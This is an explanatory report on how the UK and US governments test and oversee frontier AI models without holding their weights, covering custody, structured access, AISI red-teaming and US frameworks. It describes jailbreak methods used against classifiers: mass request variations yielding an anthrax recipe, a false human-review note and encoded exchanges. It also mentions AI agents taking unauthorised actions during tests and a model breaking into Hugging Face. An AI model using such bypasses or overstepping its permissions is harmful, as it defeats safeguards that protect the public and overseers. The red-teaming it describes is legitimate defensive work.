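# Government testing and oversight of frontier AI models without custody of their weights

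## What it means to hold a model's weights, and what governments want from a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies in the United States and China build them, and the leading American companies keep their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Governments want to know whether a new model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they also want to use the same models in their own ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. Both aims raise the question of who should hold the file that contains the model. Each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal it from, so governments and developers have looked for ways to let a state test or use a model without receiving the file.

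### The weights

That file contains the model's weights. A model of this kind is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts, a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of data. Everything the model can do depends on their values. The plan of the calculation, called the architecture, takes up far less space. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

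Producing a model's weights costs far more than running them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone wanting to reproduce such a model needs comparable data, chips and skill. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. These figures describe models that are now old, and the weights of a leading model are worth more to a thief today, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

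Weights are nonetheless easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with know-how, which sits in code, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A company can keep its weights on a few monitored servers. Weights are also large, and several terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of notes.

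### Using a model and having it

A customer with application programming interface (API) access sends inputs to a model on someone else's machines and receives its outputs, while the weights stay where they are. The developer can see each request, refuse it, or pass it through a classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. The developer can also fix a fault for every customer at once and close a customer's account.

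A developer's controls don't work on a copy of the weights that someone else holds. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), downloadable weights are distinctive partly because the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. Websites that host models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can still run it or post it elsewhere. They can also retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes these points about models that companies release on purpose, and adds that stolen weights would pose similar risks when held by people with no reputation or licence to lose.

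API access can still let someone copy some of a model's abilities. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries on a large scale to "distil" its models, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. But the imitation has its own weights, and the developer of the original has a chance of detecting and blocking the queries.

Guarding a model's weights makes sense only while the model can do things that freely downloadable ones cannot. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the lead of closed models at less than a year. A joint British and American government assessment that July, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, tested whether Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, could exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the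 most capable closed models averaged 20. The closed models ran with safeguards off, so the test compared raw ability. On that evidence, closed models' weights were still worth stealing, but secrecy protects a developer's lead for months rather than years.

### Custody

An organisation has custody of a model when it has the weights in a form that it can copy, run to get outputs, or alter without anyone else's consent. Altering the weights means changing their numerical values, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. An organisation that has the file can usually do all three, but under some of the following arrangements an organisation has only some of these abilities.

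| Arrangement | Can the holder copy? | Can the holder run? | Can the holder alter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | No | While the developer permits it | No |
| API account with fine-tuning | No | While the developer permits it | Within limits the developer sets |
| Sealed machine on the customer's premises, with no remote switch | No | Yes | No |
| Readable backup in a vault, with no suitable computers | Yes | No | No |
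| Downloaded file and enough chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither kind of API customer has custody, because everything they do depends on the developer's continued consent. This includes customers who fine-tune a model, as OpenAI has let them do with GPT-5 without giving them a copy. The owner of the sealed machine has custody in only one respect. Copying matters most of the three, because a holder who can copy the file needs only computers to do the other two, and the developer can't get the file back if it later changes its mind.

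In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make a related distinction between reading a model's internals and writing to them. Anyone with full permission to read the weights can in effect copy them. Someone with permission to write to them can remove the model's refusals or plant a hidden behaviour that remains in the model for every later user.

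Custody is also different from physical location. A developer can have full custody of weights on a server it rents abroad. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that would enforce custody of the weights, partly so that models could run in highly sensitive national-security settings where existing protected chips are not secure enough. If such hardware worked, a government could have the machine in its own building and still be unable to extract the model.

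Legal control is a third, separate matter. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. An official can therefore decide who may use a model without having a copy of it, as long as those who have copies obey. Conversely, a company whose weights have leaked may keep every legal right over them but be unable to make strangers delete the file.

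### The custodian set

A model's custodian set is all the organisations that have custody of it. The set may include more organisations than the developer lists as partners. For example, a cloud company that hosts the weights belongs in the set if its staff could read them off the machines.

Giving the weights to another holder adds risk even if that holder is friendly, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose which holder to steal it from. Each holder brings its own staff, contractors, networks and backups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extra, less secure copies as a known route to breaches of sensitive data, with past cases at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. RAND therefore advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access to them.

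The best-known loss of a frontier model followed this pattern. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent without anyone having to break into Meta. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and poor protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known theft of weights that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred, since a competent intelligence service would not announce one and the victim might never notice, but the public record gives more reason to worry about sharing than about theft.

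Giving a government a copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft, even if the government guards its copy better than the company guards the original. It might do so, as states have classified intelligence about attackers that developers lack, but the original keeps all its weaknesses. A friendly agency can also come under new leadership, or retrain the model for a purpose that the developer would have refused, and by then the developer can't stop it by withdrawing access. How fast the danger grows with each holder depends on how likely each is to lose its copy and on whether one holder can act alone.

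### Degrees of access, and structured access

Outsiders need some access to a model to examine it, and people usually describe that access in three grades. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets them out as follows.

Black-box access means that a tester can see only the model's outputs. For example, a tester might ask the model for help growing a dangerous virus and read the reply. Access is still black-box if the developer provides a version that doesn't refuse requests, because the tester can't see the model's internals.

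With grey-box access, the tester can see or adjust some of the model's internals. For example, the tester might read the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on a set of examples.

White-box access lets a tester examine and change all of a model's internals. The tester could record the activity in each layer while the model answers a question, look for a pattern associated with lying, and change that pattern to see whether the answer changes.

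Deeper access generally makes for a better test, and it does not require custody of the weights, although the term "white-box access" can suggest that it does. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as including the weights themselves, whereas Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers, or invite the testers on site. Custody depends on whether the tester can take away a copy of the weights. Withholding that copy protects the model imperfectly, since a skilled tester can work out parts of its design, and conceivably some of its weights, from detailed readings of its internals.

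The general name for such arrangements is structured access, which means letting outsiders do specified things with a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. The term comes from *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), a paper about how developers should release models to the public. Debate at the time centered on which files and findings a laboratory should publish or withhold. Shevlane observed that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without possessing the information. Shevlane compared structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API.

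Publishing only part of the information needed to run a model does not give the same control as offering the model through an interface. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies. Its makers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Partial disclosure could not have given people the good replies without the bad ones. A developer who offers a model through an interface can at least try to do this, by setting rules on who may use the model and for what, and by putting up barriers that stop users from modifying or reproducing the model to escape those rules.

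Critics said the idea would concentrate power in the hands of developers. Shevlane answered that governments could regulate decisions about access, or that developers could delegate them to others. This is a fair answer for a government with authority over the developer, but a much weaker one for a government that is only a customer, and weaker still for one in another country.

### Assurance and use

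Governments ask for two kinds of things. The first is assurance about what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. This includes whether the model can help build weapons or automate cyberattacks, whether it deceives its users or pursues aims of its own, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before their release (pre-deployment testing) under voluntary agreements with companies. The testers need the model for days or weeks, after which they can give up their access and keep their findings.

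The second family is use, meaning running the model for the state's own work, which has no natural end date. An intelligence agency may not want the developer to see its questions, a military user may need answers that the commercial version refuses to give, and either may need the model most in a crisis, when a foreign supplier is least dependable. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, though they concede that the danger lies mostly ahead, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Even so, when Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, government users in allied countries lost them without warning or contractual remedy. Such an interruption is more serious for use than for testing, because it could halt an operation rather than just delay a test.

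The demand for use is therefore more likely to lead to a request for the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for allied states to train a frontier model together, compares two ways of sharing the result. Every country could use one central API, which lowers the risk of theft or misuse, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country to run locally, which would be somewhat faster. The paper acknowledges that member states may want the weights anyway. Each state that received them could add another custodian.

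The two families of demands partly overlap. A test that relies on classified questions needs the same secrecy as an intelligence agency's daily work, and a government that means to depend on a model will want to test it first. But the demands raise different problems when someone else holds the weights. Assurance depends on how much a tester can learn through someone else's interface, while use depends on whether a state can rely on a model that someone else can change or switch off. How much of each demand can a government meet without holding a copy of the weights itself?

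## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models before release

Since 2023, Britain has used AISI to test models that American companies have built and still hold, usually before their public release. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). No law requires developers to cooperate. The institute gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees and, as became clear in September 2026, the American government doesn't object.

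### From Bletchley Park to regular access

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

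The summit also produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute, but nobody could enforce it. By May 2024, Politico had reported that AISI could not get access to some developers' models, and Computer Weekly wrote that a Commons committee on science and technology had expressed concern about those reports. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld its models.

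The AI Security Institute (AISI) nevertheless gained wider access to models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that in its first year it published results on four large language models and carried out several tests before release. In December 2024, Britain and the United States published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises. In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AISI received the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The institute then had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding.

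### One test from start to finish

A test begins with an agreement between AISI and the developer. Each company has a separate agreement, and all are voluntary, so in practice the developer decides which models the testers see and when.

The developer then supplies the model, usually in several versions. One is a safeguards-off variant, which the companies call "helpful-only", with refusal training or misuse filters reduced or removed. Testers need it because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describe what each company supplied.

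| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from wholly unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Prototypes not open to the public | Early versions of its classifiers, before and after launch |
| Live information | The written reasoning of the models that monitor users | The scores its classifiers gave to each attempt |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, detailed content rules |
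| Enforcement | Account bans and some other defences off during tests | Not listed |
| Weights | Not listed | Not listed |

No published account of these tests, whether from the institute, the companies or the press, reports a transfer of weights. Most of what AISI received concerns the safeguards more than the model. Testers can see from a classifier's score how close an attack came to detection, but not what happens inside the model it guards. On the scale used by Charnock and colleagues, this is black-box access to the model, with an unusually good view of its defences. AISI also lists fine-tuning among its methods, which would count as grey-box access where a developer allows it. According to The Star, AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models.

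The AI Security Institute set out three tiers of testing, which vary in length, and called the scheme a work in progress. Automated tests across many subjects take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand and devising new attacks. For a large jump in ability, experts may work on the model for several weeks. The institute says tight deadlines before a release are a key difficulty. A short test is more likely to miss an ability than to indicate one the model lacks.

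AISI's tests for misuse cover two main fields. In chemistry and biology, the institute asks the model open questions, and another AI system grades the answers against a marking scheme that specialists wrote. Specialists also question the model directly, and some studies compare people who use the model with people who have only an internet search. In cybersecurity, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

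Separately, a red team tests the safeguards by acting as attackers. Its members look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising requests that work on many harmful questions. In May 2026, a visiting reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations of the request until it gave them a recipe.

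AISI reports the vulnerabilities it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them, and then AISI tests again. It worked this way with OpenAI from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers. One group of vulnerabilities had let people pass harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation.

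Testers got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic judged this a weakness of the whole design and restructured its safeguards.

These accounts leave unclear how many faults the companies fixed. OpenAI received and sorted more than a dozen reports, but doesn't state how many of the reported faults it fixed. Anthropic gives no total and doesn't separate AISI's discoveries from those of its American counterpart, CAISI. Both companies had reason to present the work favourably. AISI's own statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but adds no figures.

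The better evidence of improvement is that attacks became much harder. By the end of the work with OpenAI, the testers needed sophisticated methods to develop a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings in the process, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. That improvement applied to one generation of safeguards. In spring 2026 the red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It doubts that the science is mature enough to certify a model as safe.

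### The Mythos test of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing and published its results six days after the announcement.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of trial. In the first, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest flag-finding tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was closer to a real attack and used an imitation company network built by AISI. An intruder must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten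 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which imitated industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. The practice networks were also easier than real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version a month later, which took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

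The British government tested the model itself without having a copy of it, at a time when hardly anyone could use it. It had the results early enough to warn British organisations to install security updates and tighten their access controls. Running the model on Anthropic's terms was enough to measure what it could do when someone directed it to attack.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

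Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, to approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro, drawing on a Financial Times report, said in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI could still test Fable 5.1, a version of the same underlying model on sale to the public, as any customer could. But Fable blocks much of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows, which is the work AISI most wants to examine. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had also missed the period before launch when Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

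Anthropic gave no direct explanation. It said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. That can't be the whole reason, because Ticong notes that AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had also limited it to selected American organisations. Anthropic had since paused some outside cyber evaluations, after AI agents took unauthorised actions during AISI's tests in July. The pause may explain the difference, although Anthropic has not said so. British officials privately feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. The Cabinet Office publicly replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before.

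On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models at issue as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had just launched.

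The White House wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force, because if a model is good at finding flaws in software, the software should be repaired before more people have the model. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones, so delaying AISI's access also delays the people who defend them. The claim of a settled policy is harder to reconcile with the test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with that model when AISI received it.

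It is also unclear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) treats Anthropic's decision as a result of the American order. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. The model had been out for more than three weeks when the request became public.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers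 and the US government. It did not name the models, so it does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

The interruption had lasted 17 days if counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, or nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

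### The debate on a statutory duty

A legal duty on developers to submit their models seems the obvious remedy, and a British government has promised something like it. In its reply to Clark's committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and to establish the institute in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Parliament has not passed such a law. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, and defended the voluntary system in the meantime.

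*Guardrails for growth*, a report published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British arrangements. They include the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

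On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), said in a speech that independent testing before release should become an established requirement. According to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, Metreweli compared such testing with the checks on aircraft and medicines, and warned that nobody can recall a model after its release. Metreweli also contrasted AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

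On television the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law. He argued that American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so a British law could do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that ministers would rather seek common international safeguards through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. As of early December 2026, Britain has no law requiring testing, and its government opposes introducing one unilaterally.

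*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A power to inspect when ministers see a need is narrower than a duty to submit every model, so the clause doesn't strictly contradict Reynolds. But it would face the same difficulty if a foreign company refused access.

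Whether a legal duty would have helped in September depends on who was responsible for Mythos 5.1 not being submitted. If Anthropic chose not to submit it, a British law that covered the model might have changed that decision. A duty limited to products on sale in Britain would not have covered it, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If the White House was responsible, a British law would have left Anthropic with contradictory demands from two governments. The company would very likely have obeyed the US government, which can prosecute its executives, as it had obeyed the US Commerce Department's order in June. Reynolds is therefore right that a law passed by Britain alone would be weak against Washington. Such a law could still be useful against a reluctant company that wants British customers, and supporters of voluntary access have to account for the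 voluntary arrangement having just failed.

### What an ally gains from access that another government can interrupt

AISI keeps what it has learned even if its access to new models is interrupted. When the White House intervened, Britain still had its measurements of Mythos Preview and the methods it had developed to make them, and the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic had made in 2025 still protected everyone who used their products. During an interruption the tester cannot examine the next model, which is tolerable for assurance if the interruption is brief.

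A complete loss of privileged access would delay much of Britain's knowledge of new models by some months. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test a public model after its release through an ordinary account, though with the safeguards on. It could also examine freely downloadable models without anyone's permission. AISI reports on its website that recent downloadable models match the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The delay matters because defenders could otherwise use those months to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

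The larger weakness is that early access is most likely to fail for the models that matter most. The American reason for going first is to secure American systems, and that reason is strongest for a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Britain could keep receiving every ordinary model on time but still have to wait for the few that its security services most need to understand. An ally in this position should treat early access as a valuable supplement and plan its defences assuming that a warning may come late.

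Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) draw a similar conclusion in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They urge AISI to build up work that doesn't depend on privileged access, such as setting standards for private testing firms. Some other governments' institutes, including in the United States, already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Such work might also help AISI keep its access, since developers have more reason to admit testers who find faults their own staff missed.

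Custody of the weights would not have solved the problem AISI faced in September. If Anthropic had given Britain the weights of Mythos 5, the institute could have kept studying that model indefinitely, but it would still have needed Anthropic to deliver Mythos 5.1. It would also have had to protect the weights from theft. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from taking their models.

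## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the 2026 voluntary framework

The American government has more leverage than the British government over the companies that build the leading closed models, because those companies are American and it can put pressure on them in many ways. Like Britain, it has sought access to models through voluntary agreements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, made the first agreements in 2024. In June 2026 President Trump added a second process and put an intelligence agency in charge of its central judgement. Within weeks, White House officials were helping to decide which customers could use a new model.

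### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, when it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, but that the agreements did not provide for public transparency. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

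On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses CAISI, described them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release and again afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards turned off. Staff from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

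By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total is for evaluations, not models, and may include tests done after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which some tests need because the questions themselves are secret. To find out whether a model can reproduce a classified method of attack, a tester has to describe the method or at least hint at it, and the developer could read the question if the tester used an ordinary API account.

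NIST's announcement does not specify where the model runs during a classified test or who holds the weights at that point. At least three arrangements would fit its wording:

- The developer could run the model on its own machines, after the government had cleared them for secret material. The custodian set would stay the same.
- A cloud company could run it in a classified data centre. That company would join the set if its staff could read the weights.
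- The developer could deliver a copy to a government laboratory, and the government would then have custody for as long as it kept the copy.

The announcement is therefore no evidence that the government has received a model's weights, and no evidence that it hasn't.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other officials.

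One was a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. A model that scores above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The release to partners may come well before any release to the public.

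An earlier draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The firm also notes that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The signed order includes the secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but never mentions CAISI, the government's main testing centre for AI.

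The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements because its threshold depends only on cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its agreements.

The order does not define "access," and its text does not settle whether the drafters meant holding a model's weights or using the model through an API. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Those precautions would make sense if officials were going to hold the weights. They would also make sense for an API account, because a disloyal employee could do harm with a strong hacking model whose safeguards are off, even without being able to copy it.

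One clause bars reading the order as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods, the partner scheme and a new clearinghouse for software flaws could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, at the start of August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

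On 4 August officials went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish it, leaving researchers, allied governments and companies outside the process to guess at its contents. The invited companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, so they had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

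Little is known about the final text, but according to the same report, it had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. That omission mattered more after an AI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Officials could have published more than they did. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, published in the federal managers' magazine Government Executive, that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI while many of its details stayed confidential. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to release the text, according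 to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

### The records in the Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four government bodies on 1 September, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The first response was 132 pages, nearly all blanked out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who published extracts, writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he found little in them beyond the fact that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

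In September the two sides reached an agreement under which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still refused to hand over the key documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, though it had to list them, describe each one and give a legal ground for keeping it secret. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the list.

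| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

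Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. In response, the government identified the draft order from May but withheld it. Allen argues that the review process has no legal authority. That overstates the problem if the process is really voluntary, because a president needs little authority to invite companies to cooperate, but the objection is much stronger if companies suffer for declining.

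The most informative items on the list are the 28 messages identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government argued for withholding the messages on the ground that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national-security purposes. So it appears that a developer sent in a list of customers, and officials replied with the names they had cleared. The first message dates from 25 June, so officials were already clearing customers five weeks before the framework was finished.

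### Deciding who may use a model

In July CNBC had reported much the same from two anonymous sources. Until then Anthropic had chosen who could use its Mythos models through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both companies now needed the government's approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The list of withheld records is better evidence than the anonymous sources because it is the government's own description of its messages. It does not show whether officials rejected any customer a company proposed, or what would have happened to a company that ignored them.

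The government did not need to hold any weights to do any of this, because officials who can influence a developer can influence whose accounts it opens or closes. The control that lets a company protect its model from thieves also makes it easy for the company to carry out a government's wishes.

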